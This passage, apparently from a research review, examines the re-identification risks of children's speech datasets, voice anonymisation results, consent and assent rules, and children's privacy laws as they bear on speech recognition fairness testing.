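| 3 million | about 1 | about 50% |
| 6 million | 1.41 | 41% |

The software accepted a wrong pair about once in every 2.4 million comparisons. This rate stayed fairly stable as the sets grew, so larger sets produced more false matches, while the number of true matches could never exceed five.

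A large dataset protects its speakers only if the attacker has named recordings of few of them. In one experiment, the named set included every anonymous speaker, and the speaker-matching software made 0.008 false matches per true match at 6 million comparisons, a precision of 99%.

The type of recording also matters. The team repeated the attack on speech tests from 941 Mayo Clinic patients, using named recordings of patients repeating sentences. When the unnamed recordings were also repeated sentences, two-thirds of the matches were right. When they contained only a long "aaaah", almost none were. But when the attacker had named recordings of the same vowel, about 72% of the matches were right (0.39 false matches per true one). Publishing an unusual kind of recording is therefore safer only until someone publishes named recordings of the same kind.

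Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is low when the attacker has to search a large set, and they point out that most people who receive research data have no reason to attack it. Their figures may be too high, because the network had already trained on most of the VoxCeleb recordings. But they tested only a single design, and better speaker recognition would raise the risk. They are more worried about public datasets. Some companies have built face search engines from billions of photographs found online, and an equivalent for voices would include public research recordings. Anyone who searched it for a voice could then come across a research participant by accident.

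### Why small and rare groups are more exposed

Demographic labels let an attacker skip most of the comparisons. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 nameless speakers, the attacker has recordings of 6,000 named people, and a minority makes up 3% of each set. Without labels, the attacker has to make 6 million comparisons. With an ethnicity label, the attacker can compare only the 30 minority speakers with the 180 named people from the same minority, which takes 5,400 comparisons. If one in 2.4 million comparisons gives a false match, the expected number of false matches is about 0.002, so almost any match would be right.

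That false-match rate comes from a varied group of celebrities. People with the same accent sound more alike, so the rate within a minority is probably higher. But even if it were a hundred times higher, the attacker could expect only about 0.2 false matches. The same labels help the attacker much less with majority speakers, who make up 97% of each set, because more than 5.6 million comparisons remain.

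*CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 61 speech datasets for research on dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by damage to the nervous system. Four of the datasets are the extreme case, with only one speaker each. The team ran the method of Wiepert and colleagues on three of these, using a reference set of about 2,300 speakers. For two of the people, precision was between 0.017 and 0.14, so at least 86% of the matches were wrong. For the third, precision was 0.82.

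Muller and colleagues call this speaker an outlier. They do not attribute this to the disorder, since a larger study found people with dysarthria about as easy to recognise as healthy speakers. The cause could be the person's voice or the microphone, and one case isn't enough to tell which. Still, the result shows that an average is a poor guide to the risk for the most exposed person in a dataset.

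When the search covered only one person, precision approached 100% for all three. Muller and colleagues warn that someone with the clinic's patient list could name the participant from an ordinary description of such a dataset, with the country, diagnosis, clinic, protocol and date of agreement. They published only the language and the type of condition.

### What the words and the labels give away

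People who talk freely on a recording may mention where they live or work, or their relatives' names. Software that disguises the voice leaves these details in, because it is designed to keep the words. Even without such details, a person's habits of speech can help identify them. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, cite an earlier experiment in which the words alone were enough to re-identify some speakers.

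Scripts avoid this problem because a speaker who reads "play the song Abbey Road" doesn't reveal an address. The Sonos recordings are therefore safer in this respect than the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used. But scripts also remove the grammar of a dialect, as the previous section explained.

Labels can point to one person without any analysis of the audio. In the test portion of the Sonos dataset, whose speakers have labels for gender, age band and regional group, the Asian group has 32 speakers and 5,228 recordings. Sekkat and colleagues report that 2% of those recordings come from people aged 55 to 100:

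5,228 × 0.02 ≈ 105 recordings

Adults in the dataset recorded 193 commands each on average, so all 105 recordings probably come from one person. The published percentage is rounded, but even 2.5% would be only 131 recordings. The 42 to 54 band has 4% of the group's recordings, or about 209, which also suggests roughly one person.

Someone who knows that a neighbour took part could use the age and background labels to find the neighbour's recordings without comparing any voices. For anyone else, the labels pick out a set of files but don't reveal a name, because a great many people in the United States fit the description. The risk is greater when an attacker can combine the labels with the voice.

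More labels create more of these single-person groups. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, labelled 72 celebrities by gender, three age bands, 29 accents and six types of profession. Of the 72, 38.9% had a combination that nobody else shared, and 65.3% were in a group of fewer than five. A larger sample would have a smaller share of unique people, but the test portion of OK Aura has only 47 speakers.

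### How long a child's recording stays matchable

Most of these experiments used adult voices. According to the abstract of *Speaker anonymization for children's oral reading assessment* (2026), there is little work on disguising children's voices, although educational software increasingly uses them.

A recording of a child probably becomes harder to match with the speaker's current voice each year, because the pitch and resonances of the voice fall as the child grows, and both affect a speaker embedding. Wiepert and colleagues expect a similar effect in patients whose speech deteriorates over months or years. None of the studies cited here recorded the same children repeatedly, so how many years it takes for matching to fail is unknown.

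A child's voice changes as she grows up, but this protects her only if an attacker has no recordings from her childhood. If a parent posted a video of her at age seven, an attacker could match it with a research recording from the same year even after she has grown up, and the video may include her name and school.

Children's recordings also tend to come from a few schools, which limits the number of possible speakers. Checking 30 children in a reading study against named recordings of all 200 pupils at their school takes only 6,000 comparisons, and every child in the study is among those 200. This is close to the situation in which Wiepert and colleagues reached a precision of 99%, although children of the same age may sound more alike than celebrities do.

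### What else software can take from a voice

Software can also estimate traits that nobody labelled. Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers on speaker embeddings from nearly 6,000 celebrities and tested them on other speakers. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with that of guessing at random in proportion to category size.

| Trait | Guessing | From one recording | From many recordings of the person |
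|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age (three bands) | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent (29 types) | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession (six types) | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Software can infer a speaker's gender almost with certainty, but its estimate of age from a single recording is only slightly better than guessing. The accent labels are nationalities taken from Wikipedia, so the test does not measure how well software can infer ethnicity. A classifier that inferred ethnicity from accent would also make systematic mistakes. For example, it might well label the Black speakers whom Koenecke and colleagues studied in Rochester as white, because they used few features of African American English.

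Researchers have already reused speech collections to infer speakers' traits. Rusti and colleagues describe the Mixer collection of telephone calls and other recordings, which was made to develop speaker recognition. Its speakers reported their ethnicity, education, height, weight and smoking habits. Later teams used the collection to estimate age, detect smokers and predict demographic traits from speakers' word choices.

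Voice cloning, which generates new speech in a particular person's voice, needs very little audio. *LiveAnon* (2026) presents a system that disguises speakers by giving them all one stranger's voice, taken from a three-second sample. The tests cover how well the system hides the original speaker, not how closely the output resembles the stranger. Still, the children in the Sonos dataset made an average of 96 recordings each, at about 3.5 seconds per recording, which gives more than five and a half minutes of audio per child, over 100 times the length of that sample.

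An attacker who wants to deceive a child's family with a cloned voice has to know whose voice it is. Other uses of a cloned child's voice do not require this, so removing names does not protect against them. Replacing the voice before publication would protect against them, because a clone would then copy the replacement.

### How voice anonymisation works

Voice anonymisation software replaces the speaker's voice and tries to keep the words. Whether the result counts as anonymous in law is a separate question, which depends partly on what else an attacker could combine with it. There are three main methods:

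- Signal processing shifts the resonances of the voice by a formula, without any machine learning.
- Voice conversion separates a recording into the speech sounds, the pitch and the speaker embedding. It swaps the embedding for that of another speaker, who may be artificial, and generates new audio from the parts.
- Transcription and synthesis turns the recording into text with ASR, and a synthetic voice then reads the text aloud. Nothing of the original voice remains except what affected the transcript.

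The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition held in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, tests voice-disguising systems against simulated attackers. An "ignorant" attacker compares disguised recordings with ordinary recordings of named people. A "lazy-informed" attacker first runs the named recordings through the same disguise. A "semi-informed" attacker also trains the matching software on disguised speech. The organisers rank the systems by their results against this last attacker, the strongest of the three.

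The privacy score is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the attacker wrongly accepts different-speaker pairs as often as it wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs. A score of 0% means the attacker is always right and 50% means it does no better than chance, so a higher score means more privacy. Undisguised speech scored 4.6% in the 2024 test.

The precision of an attack depends on the mix of pairs compared as well as on the error rate. The 2024 test had 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 from different speakers. At an equal error rate of 4.6%, the attacker accepts about 951 true pairs and 950 false ones, so only half of its matches are right.

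The organisers measure how useful the disguised recordings remain by running ASR on them to get a word error rate (WER), and by checking how often software can still recognise whether the speaker sounds angry, happy, sad or neutral. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on the emotion test.

### What the latest tests found

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 36 systems entered in 2024. Only six reached an equal error rate of 40%, and two of those had broken the competition's rules. The table compares two of the six with three standard systems that the organisers supplied for 2026. The standard systems' scores come from *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026), and the results for undisguised speech are from the 2026 test.

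| System | Test | Equal error rate (higher is more private) | WER | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised speech | 2026 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71% |
| Transcription and synthesis (T8-1) | 2024 | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |
| Neural audio codec (T10-2, broke a rule) | 2024 | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Signal processing (B2) | 2026 | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53% |
| Phonetic transcription and synthesis (B3) | 2026 | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35% |
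| Voice conversion (B5) | 2026 | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38% |

Transcribing a recording and synthesizing new speech from the text hides the speaker almost perfectly but loses most of the emotion. Altering the voice with signal processing barely hides the speaker and garbles more words than the other methods.

Scores from 2024 and 2026 are not comparable, as *LiveAnon* also warns. In 2024, four of the organisers' six standard systems reached an equal error rate of 20%. In 2026 the organisers kept four systems unchanged, and only one of them reached 20%. The test was harder because the organisers gave the attacker about 9,000 hours of converted voices to train on and added pairs of speakers of different genders. A disguise that looks strong against this year's attacker may fail against a later one, and nobody can take back a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it.

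The English test recordings come from only 40 people reading audiobooks. Dufour and colleagues tested 4,949 Common Voice speakers, using two of the standard systems and three attackers. Every speaker was also in the attacker's named set, so this is a worst case. For most speakers, an attacker with one disguised recording per speaker could link almost none of the recordings to the right person. With five recordings per speaker, the attacker linked most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts.

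Which speakers were easiest to link depended on the system, the attacker and the number of recordings. For each of the 18 combinations, the team listed the quarter of speakers who were easiest to link. About 87% of speakers appeared on at least one list, but only five were on all 18. A researcher therefore cannot make a dataset safe by testing once and removing the speakers who are easiest to recognise.

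The effect of extra recordings is a particular problem for fairness research. To test whether a gap between groups is real, researchers have to know which recordings come from the same person, as the calculation for the Sonos data showed. A dataset therefore needs a code for each speaker, and an attacker can use that code to combine all of the speaker's recordings.

Labels attached to a recording further weaken the protection from altering the voice. Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, gave the Common Voice speakers invented home locations that matched census figures for Rutland, a small English county. They measured how often an attacker's search picked out exactly one record, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

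With one disguised recording per speaker and no location, the attacker succeeded 38% of the time, barely better than chance. With the smallest census area and the size of the household, it succeeded 72% of the time. Location alone would have given a success rate of about 38% on average. Most of the gain came from combining location with the voice, which had seemed useless when the attacker had too many people to compare. Researchers rarely publish locations this precise, and an age band or a region would probably help the attacker less.

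### Children, accents and other languages

The few results for children look good but come from a weak test. Tushar, Miao and Tong (2026) adapted a system to children by training it on MyST, the collection of American children's speech. They reported equal error rates of 45% for children aged 8 to 11 in MyST and 40% for children aged 6 to 10 in another collection. Both results are labelled "OA", which in this field usually means that original recordings of named people were compared with anonymised ones. That test assumes the ignorant attacker, the weakest of the three. The adaptation also made the disguised speech easier to understand, which suggests that software developed on adults distorts children's voices.

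The evidence on accented speech is mostly indirect. Dufour and colleagues mention earlier tests in which a standard anonymisation system protected some genders and dialects better than others, though other studies did not always find the same gaps. An accent can also remain after the voice is altered and help identify the speaker, a problem that *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) addresses.

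Quality can vary a lot between languages. The 2026 challenge added French, Spanish and German, and Miao and colleagues report results for a system that transcribes the speech and reads the transcript in a synthetic voice, generating new pitch and rhythm.

| Language | Equal error rate after disguise | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 46.5% | 5.7% | 22.5% |
| Spanish | 45.7% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
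| German | 47.3% | 5.9% | 31.3% |
| English | 22.7% | 6.3% | 13.6% |

In languages other than English, altering the voice makes speakers nearly unrecognisable, but the speech recognition system gets between a sixth and a third of the words wrong. These are widely spoken languages with plenty of training data, so results for minority languages would probably be worse.

### Does the disguise erase what a fairness study needs?

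Disguising a speaker's voice often distorts a test of speech recognition errors. If the disguise gives a six-year-old an adult voice, it removes the high resonances that cause some of the errors, and the test will show a smaller gap between children's and adults' error rates than the real product would produce.

Disguising a voice can also add errors. Voice conversion and transcription both depend on speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with children and speakers of minority dialects. If the software misrecognizes a child's *thing* as *sing*, the new recording contains *sing*, and every ASR system under test will appear to make the same mistake. Transcription can also standardize a dialect. A speaker of African American English may say *tes'* and the synthetic voice will pronounce *test*, which hides an error that ASR would have made. The software may also insert the missing verb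 in *she happy*, which creates a mismatch with the transcript.

Altering the voice can distort error rates by as much as the gaps researchers want to measure. In the 2026 challenge, it raised the word error rate on French recordings by about 17 percentage points. Koenecke and colleagues found a gap of 16 points between Black and white speakers.

Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence that disguising a voice obscures the speaker's accent. After four kinds of disguise, their accent classifier's accuracy on single recordings fell from 64% to between 38% and 52% (guessing would give 39%). Their gender classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to between 47% and 80%. The team had trained the classifiers only on undisguised speech, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar audio. The loss of detail did not reliably protect speakers, since some attacks that matched them by their estimated traits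 worked about as well on disguised recordings as on the originals.

Voice-disguising software can preserve a particular feature of speech if its designers know which one matters. In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026), clinicians assessed original and disguised recordings of people in psychological crisis and of patients with cleft palates, and their judgements agreed closely. They also considered the disguised versions suitable for controlled sharing with outside researchers. The cleft palate result is more relevant here because the clinicians rated how nasal the speech sounded, a detail of pronunciation that an ordinary disguise might remove.

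A fairness study rarely has such a list of features. Its purpose is often to discover which voices an ASR system fails on, including for reasons nobody has thought of, and a designer cannot tell the software to preserve a feature nobody has identified. To check that the gap between groups stayed the same, someone would have to run the same ASR system on both the original and the disguised recordings, so they would still need the originals. The check would hold only for the ASR systems they had tried.

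Disguised recordings are more useful for research on grammar and vocabulary than for testing speech recognition. A system that converts the voice without first turning the speech into text may leave *she happy* as the speaker said it, and researchers can check the new recording against the human transcript. Comparing how well speech recognition works for children and adults, or for speakers with different accents, still requires their real voices.

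## Who can agree to the recording of a child, and to what?

Fairness tests need recordings of real children, so someone has to agree to each recording on the child's behalf. Under US research rules, a parent gives permission, the child also agrees if she is old enough, and an ethics board checks both. This arrangement suits a recording that stays in one laboratory. If the researchers publish the recording, it can be used after the parent's authority over the child ends, and for purposes that nobody mentioned when the parent signed.

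### Permission and assent

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets rules for the research on people that it funds. According to HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs*, investigators must tell people what they need to know, help them understand it, and leave them free to refuse, or to stop at any time without penalty. Consent covers a particular study. Students who sign up for a pool of volunteers have not yet consented to any study, because they do not know what the studies will involve.

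Subpart D, the extra rules for children, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017). It applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports, so it does not cover a company that records children at its own expense. Privacy law still applies to that company.

Under *Definitions* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), a child is anyone too young under local law to consent to the procedures in the study. In most states that means anyone under 18. A parent gives "permission", while the child gives assent, which is an active agreement to take part and not merely a failure to object.

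Subpart D sets no minimum age for assent. The board judges whether children are capable of it from their age, maturity and psychological state, and can drop the requirement for those too young to consult. It can also waive assent from a capable child in the circumstances where it could waive an adult's consent. Under the stricter Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, researchers must seek assent from anyone able to give it and should respect a refusal. Under either, a board will probably ask for a nine-year-old's agreement but not a toddler's, so the youngest children, for whom speech recognition makes the most errors, have the least say in whether researchers record them.

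The level of risk determines how many parents must agree and whether the study can go ahead. *Research Involving Children*, guidance from the review board of the US National Institutes of Health, describes four risk categories, all of which normally require assent from children who can give it.

| Risk to the child | Further condition | Permission | Could a recording for a fairness test qualify? |
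|---|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal | None | Usually one parent | Yes, if the board accepts that the risk is minimal |
| More than minimal, with a likely direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk | One parent, or two if the board asks | Hardly ever, since the child gains nothing directly |
| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The study will probably yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Both parents, with exceptions | Only for children with a relevant condition, such as a speech disorder |
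| Any other | A serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and federal approval | Both parents, with exceptions | In theory |

Risk is minimal if it is no greater than the child would meet in daily life or in routine medical or psychological tests. Reading a few sentences into a microphone clearly meets this standard. The risk of publishing the recording is harder to judge, because any harm would come later and depend on who downloads it. If a review board decided that open release raised the risk above minimal, a study of healthy children would have almost no route to approval, since neither youth nor ethnicity is a disorder. Approval of a fairness study of children can therefore depend on the terms of release.

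*Longform recordings of everyday life* (Cychosz, Romeo and colleagues, 2020) adds that boards and funders disagree about whether researchers can ever make voice data unidentifiable. DARCLE, a network of researchers who make day-long recordings of children, notes that some boards expect complete anonymity before any sharing, a standard that suits questionnaires better than voice recordings. It advises researchers to explain the difference, which often persuades a board to withdraw an especially restrictive request.

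### Informed about what?

A parent can fully understand a consent form and still not know what she has agreed to, because the software that analyzes the recordings improves after she signs. Researchers who study language development put a small recorder in a child's pocket and leave it running all day. For years, software could do little more with these recordings than count the words, and people could transcribe only small samples by hand.

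In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025) trained a program to predict which utterances Whisper would transcribe accurately, and tested it on four existing English collections. When people had already marked where each utterance began and ended, the method selected 30% of the adult speech. Half of the selected utterances were transcribed without errors, and the average word error rate was 16%, compared with 51% when Whisper transcribed everything. Without human help, the method selected between 22% and 32% of the adult speech, depending on the collection, with somewhat more errors. One of the four collections consists of 522 day-long recordings from 44 families in New York State, made when their babies were 6 to 18 months old. Anyone who has the audio can now use the method to turn part of what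 those parents said at home into searchable text.

Researchers also put old recordings to new uses. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well AI models understand gestures and glances between small children and adults. Of its 1,208 video clips, 736 come from CHILDES, a collection of child language recordings that researchers have contributed over decades. The team had approval from Stanford's ethics board and relied on the consent that the original investigators had documented. It ran the CHILDES clips through commercial models from OpenAI and Google, but kept another set, from a parent-coaching programme with its own access rules, away from commercial services. Hansen and colleagues advise caution about cloud transcription because it is not always clear whether the company keeps a copy of the child's voice.

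Consent to unknown future research cannot be specific in the ordinary sense. Since their 2018 revision, the US rules have allowed "broad consent", in which people agree to the storage of identifiable data and to types of later research instead of a single study. Researchers can make this consent more precise by asking who may have access to the data. Cychosz and colleagues distinguish sharing with individually vetted teams, with all verified researchers and with the public. A form could offer each as a separate choice, and a parent might well accept the first and refuse the last.

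HomeBank, an archive of day-long family recordings, splits its holdings in a similar way. VanDam, Warlaumont and colleagues, in *HomeBank*, describe one database that requires special permission and another, with sensitive material removed, that is open to the public. In its *Consent Form Explanation*, HomeBank notes that most researchers ask parents to sign a release form separate from the study's consent form. It recommends telling parents that wider sharing increases the risk to their privacy and the scientific value of the data. It also suggests that researchers with older recordings go back to the families for permission. But HomeBank accepts that an earlier agreement to share data may be enough even if it wasn't written with the archive in mind, so some parents who agreed to sharing may never have heard of the archive that now holds their recordings.

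### Payment and schools

HHS considers payment common and generally acceptable, but warns boards that a given sum influences people more if it makes a real difference to their finances. The same principles apply to paying parents. For long studies, HHS recommends paying in instalments so that a family can leave halfway without losing the whole amount. It used to advise against sums so high that people would accept risks they would otherwise refuse. It deleted that advice because compensation can be an acceptable motive for taking part, but it still holds that boards should not treat payment as offsetting risk.

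That reasoning applies better to adults who are paid for their own time than to parents. When Sonos's contractor paid parents for their children's recordings, the parents received the money but the children bore the risk. But paying nothing distorts a dataset, since families who cannot spare the time will stay away. A modest payment for the parent's time, with something small for the child, would reduce both problems.

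Schools make recruitment much easier, and Hansen and colleagues recommend partnerships with them, but they also make refusal harder. HHS observes that students may feel pressure to join a study if everyone else in the class does, and that patients may feel obliged when their own doctor is the investigator. Parents could feel similarly obliged to a teacher who marks their child's work. HHS also rejects the common shortcut of having the school send parents a form to return only if they object, because an unreturned form does not count as permission. Researchers may use this procedure only if the ethics board has formally waived parental permission.

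For *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024) recorded Swiss pupils aged 9 to 14 speaking English. They first obtained approval from the government institutions that review research in schools, then recruited 20 volunteer teachers. Each school's principal had to approve, and each child's legal caretaker had to consent in writing. The consent form warned of specific risks, including the chance that a project member might recognise a child's voice. Nobody received payment, only small gifts such as flowers and chocolates. The team describes no separate procedure for the pupils' own agreement, although children of that age can usually say whether they want to take part.

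A microphone that picks up a whole room can record children whose parents have not agreed. In *Inferential talk between teachers and children across play types*, a 2026 study of preschool classrooms, the researchers began filming only after they had all the consent forms back. This protects every child in the room, but it also means that a single refusal can hold up a whole class, and a parent who knows this may find it hard to say no.

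### When the child grows up

Suppose a mother lets researchers publish her seven-year-old daughter's recordings for anyone to download, and the daughter objects at 18. Under HHS's guidance, her mother's permission and her own childhood assent do not count as an adult's consent. Researchers who continue to study her need her consent, and NIH confirms that this applies even if they only analyse existing data, provided that she is identifiable. A review board can waive the requirement if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm her rights or welfare, and asking her is impracticable, for example because nobody has her current address.

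The rule protects her from the original team, which may still hold the list linking codes to names, but it probably does little to protect her from anyone else who has the file. HHS ties the duty to data from which investigators can readily identify the person, and an outside researcher with a coded recording will say that he cannot. The earlier voice-matching experiments show that he sometimes can, but he would have to carry out the attack to find out. The original team can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it cannot force them to.

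Withdrawing consent works best before a recording, or a model trained on it, is released. In the home studies reviewed in *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*, parents may switch off the recorder at any time and ask the researchers to destroy some or all of the audio. Michot and colleagues removed 23 of their 1,039 recordings because accompanying information was missing or because consent was missing or withdrawn. They decided the rest were too sensitive to publish and share them only within joint projects under a collaboration agreement, but they have published the speech recognition model they trained on the children's voices. If a family withdrew now, the team could delete the audio, but the child's small influence on the model would remain in every copy.

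HHS allows boards to require investigators to explain the consequences of withdrawing. For an open dataset, an honest explanation would be that withdrawal only stops future downloads. Some parents would still sign, but it is doubtful that their authority extends that far. A parent decides for a child only until the child can decide, and open release takes this decision away from the future adult. Parents do make other irreversible choices, from schooling to the videos they post online, but usually for the child's sake or as part of family life, whereas a research release mainly benefits other people. The 2026 review *Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism* lists how long parental consent lasts as an unresolved question.

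Licences offer partial control over shared recordings. Hansen and colleagues suggest a free agreement that forbids recipients to pass the recordings on, and TalkBank, the group of archives that includes CHILDES and HomeBank, often requires signed agreements too. An archive that knows who has each recording can at least tell those recipients when a participant withdraws.

### Siblings, friends and visitors

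A recorder in a toddler's pocket records anyone who comes near. The toddler's parents can give permission for the toddler's brothers and sisters, but not for a visiting friend, because Subpart D defines permission as the agreement of a child's own parent or guardian. A visiting aunt could consent for herself, but she may never speak to a researcher.

US states differ on whether everyone in a conversation must agree to its recording. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, a study of a wearable device that records samples of daily life, counts 11 to 13 states that require this. Lawyers disagree on the number. In California, one of these states, participants wore a prominent written warning, and the researchers' lawyers advised that anyone who read it and kept talking had passively consented. In *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data*, a study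 in Utah, the researchers use a badge although state law requires only the participant's consent. They argue that bystanders should know about the recording and have a chance to avoid it.

A badge does little to protect other children. A four-year-old cannot read it, and if she keeps talking, Subpart D does not count her failure to object as assent. The research guide *Chapter 8 IRB* describes two other approaches for families who leave home with the recorder on. Some researchers ask the family to give other people the team's contact details, while others want everyone who comes near the device to sign a consent form. The second approach would protect people much better, but few families could manage it at a playground.

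Researchers can also record less. Cychosz and colleagues describe devices that capture about 50 seconds every 12 minutes, roughly 7% of the day, and others that record continuously for up to 16 hours. Shorter samples catch fewer private conversations but cannot show how a long exchange develops. This loss matters little for a fairness test, which requires clear speech from a known child and not the speech of visitors. Hansen and colleagues recommend marking every spoken name, school and address in a transcript and discarding the matching audio.

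### When a recording reveals abuse

Researchers who hear signs of child abuse, neglect or exploitation have to report them. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* describes this as an exception to confidentiality that researchers explain to parents before recording starts. It would be dishonest to promise complete secrecy and then call the authorities. But the warning gives abusive parents a reason to decline, so the children most in need of help are probably under-represented in home recordings.

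The duty is simplest when a researcher sits with the child and hears what she says. Collections of day-long recordings can run to thousands of hours, most of which nobody hears. Automatic transcription makes it possible to search all of that audio for threats, but the cited guidance does not address whether a team that can do this must. The software makes enough errors that someone would have to listen to the recording before a transcript could count as evidence.

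Abuse also undermines the assumption behind parental permission, that parents protect their children's interests. Subpart D therefore lets a board waive permission in studies of neglected or abused children if it puts another safeguard in place, such as an independent advocate for the child. Fairness research would rarely qualify, because it does not usually focus on such children.

### What parents say they would accept

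Few studies have asked families what kinds of recording they would accept. *A survey on the attitudes of parents with young children* asked parents about monitoring babies at home for research. They accepted audio as readily as silent video. Software that anonymises the data as it records made them moderately more favourable, but about half did not change their answer, perhaps because some were already willing and others objected to the monitoring itself. Cychosz and colleagues cite a US survey in which parents said that feedback from the recordings, such as parenting advice, would make them more willing to take part.

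Both surveys asked about hypothetical research on infants, not about publishing a school-age child's voice, and neither asked children. A nine-year-old might care less about identity theft than about classmates hearing her stumble over a word, and researchers would have to ask her to find out.

### Does leaving children out protect them?

One can accept that fairness tests are useful and still defend the Artie team's decision to leave out children. A child cannot weigh the risk of later misuse, and she bears the harm if the recording leaks. She gains nothing directly from being recorded, since the benefit goes to other children and to companies that sell speech software. On this view, it is worse for researchers to help cause a leak than to fail to improve poor software.

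But research ethics does not require each participant to benefit. Subpart D's first category lets healthy children take part in minimal-risk studies that do not benefit them. Adults cannot take their place here, and Michot and colleagues' results show what children's recordings contribute. Their model, trained on the pupils' speech, had a word error rate of 30%, against 38% for a similar-sized model trained on adults reading aloud. Whisper's large model, about five times as big, had a lower error rate (25%), but it tended to correct the children's grammar. When a pupil wrongly said *have*, it wrote *has* in 23% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the model trained on pupils. Language-tutoring software built on Whisper would therefore miss many of the mistakes it was meant to correct.

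Cychosz and colleagues describe the same conflict for all vulnerable groups. Some people are studied too much because they do not understand the research or lack the power to refuse, while others miss its benefits because someone decided to protect them. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki likewise asks researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. But inclusion does not guarantee that a child will benefit, since a company can collect recordings from Black children, find that its product fails them and release it anyway. Before they sign, parents could reasonably ask what the researchers will do if the results are bad.

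The case for excluding children is strong when recordings would be released to anyone who wants them, since neither parent nor child can reverse that decision. It is much weaker when a study restricts access to the audio by agreement, because this removes most of the risk and still allows a fairness test. The Swiss project collects its recordings carefully, protects the children well and improves recognition for learners as a whole. However, it labels the recordings for school area, grade, device, activity and background noise, but not for gender, ethnicity or first language, so nobody could use those labels to check whether the model works equally well for pupils from minorities.

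Consent procedures can exclude children too. Cychosz and colleagues give the example of researchers who avoid communities where many people cannot read, for fear of exploiting them, so the resulting speech tools represent those communities badly. HHS expects forms in a language the parents understand, and it allows investigators to explain a study through videos, community meetings and question-and-answer sessions. With these methods, researchers can record children whose parents would not have got through a long form in English.

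## What do children's privacy laws allow a speech researcher to collect and share?

Unlike research ethics rules, which bind scientists because they study a child, children's privacy laws bind whoever holds the child's data. Some of these laws apply only to data collected through a website or an app. For example, the main US federal law restricts a company's reading app that records an eight-year-old reading a sentence, but not a student who makes the same recording with a handheld recorder.

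The table covers the laws a speech researcher is most likely to encounter. An operator is an organisation that runs a website, app or other online service.

| Law | Whom it binds | Age | Voice data | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), US | Operators of commercial services that collect data online from children | Under 13 | Any audio file of a child's voice; voiceprints | None |
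| Biometric Information Privacy Act, Illinois | Private organisations, except some financial institutions | Any | Voiceprints | None for research in general |
| AB 1159, California | Operators of services for schools | Pupils from preschool to age 18 or so; college students from July 2027 | Voice recordings and biometric data | Only from the ban on disclosure |
| GDPR, EU | Almost any organisation; Article 8 binds only online services | 13 to 16 for Article 8, depending on the country | Any recording of an identifiable person | Relaxes some duties |
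| UK GDPR | As in the EU | 13 for online services | As in the EU | Relaxes some duties |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, India | Organisations that process personal data in digital form | Under 18 | Any recording of an identifiable person | Yes, with conditions |

### Who has to comply with COPPA

Congress passed COPPA in 1998 to give parents control over what websites collect from young children. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule. The current text, eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, defines a child as anyone under 13. Operators of commercial online services must comply if the service is aimed at children or if they actually know they are collecting a child's data. The commission's staff guidance counts phone apps, connected toys, smart speakers and voice assistants as online services.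 Foreign companies have the same duties if they aim a service at American children.

Asking for a speaker's age can bring a company under the COPPA rule. If a speech-collection site for the general public stores the label "age 10", its owner knows that the speaker is a child. A site that never asks may stay outside COPPA, but nobody can use its recordings to compare children with adults.

The rule does not cover most university research. COPPA excludes nonprofits that the commission cannot regulate under its general powers. According to the staff guidance, this exempts most nonprofits, but not those that work for the profit of commercial members. The guidance does not mention universities, but most American universities are nonprofits or public bodies. A for-profit college would have to comply.

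COPPA also covers only information that an operator collects online from a child. On that wording, it does not apply to a researcher who records pupils with an ordinary recorder and later copies the files to a server. But a company that asks ten-year-olds to read sentences into a web page has the same duties whether it records them for a fairness test or for a game.

### Voiceprints and labels

An audio file of a child's voice counts as personal information under COPPA even if no name goes with it. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) amended the rule's definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise a person, such as voiceprints. Operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

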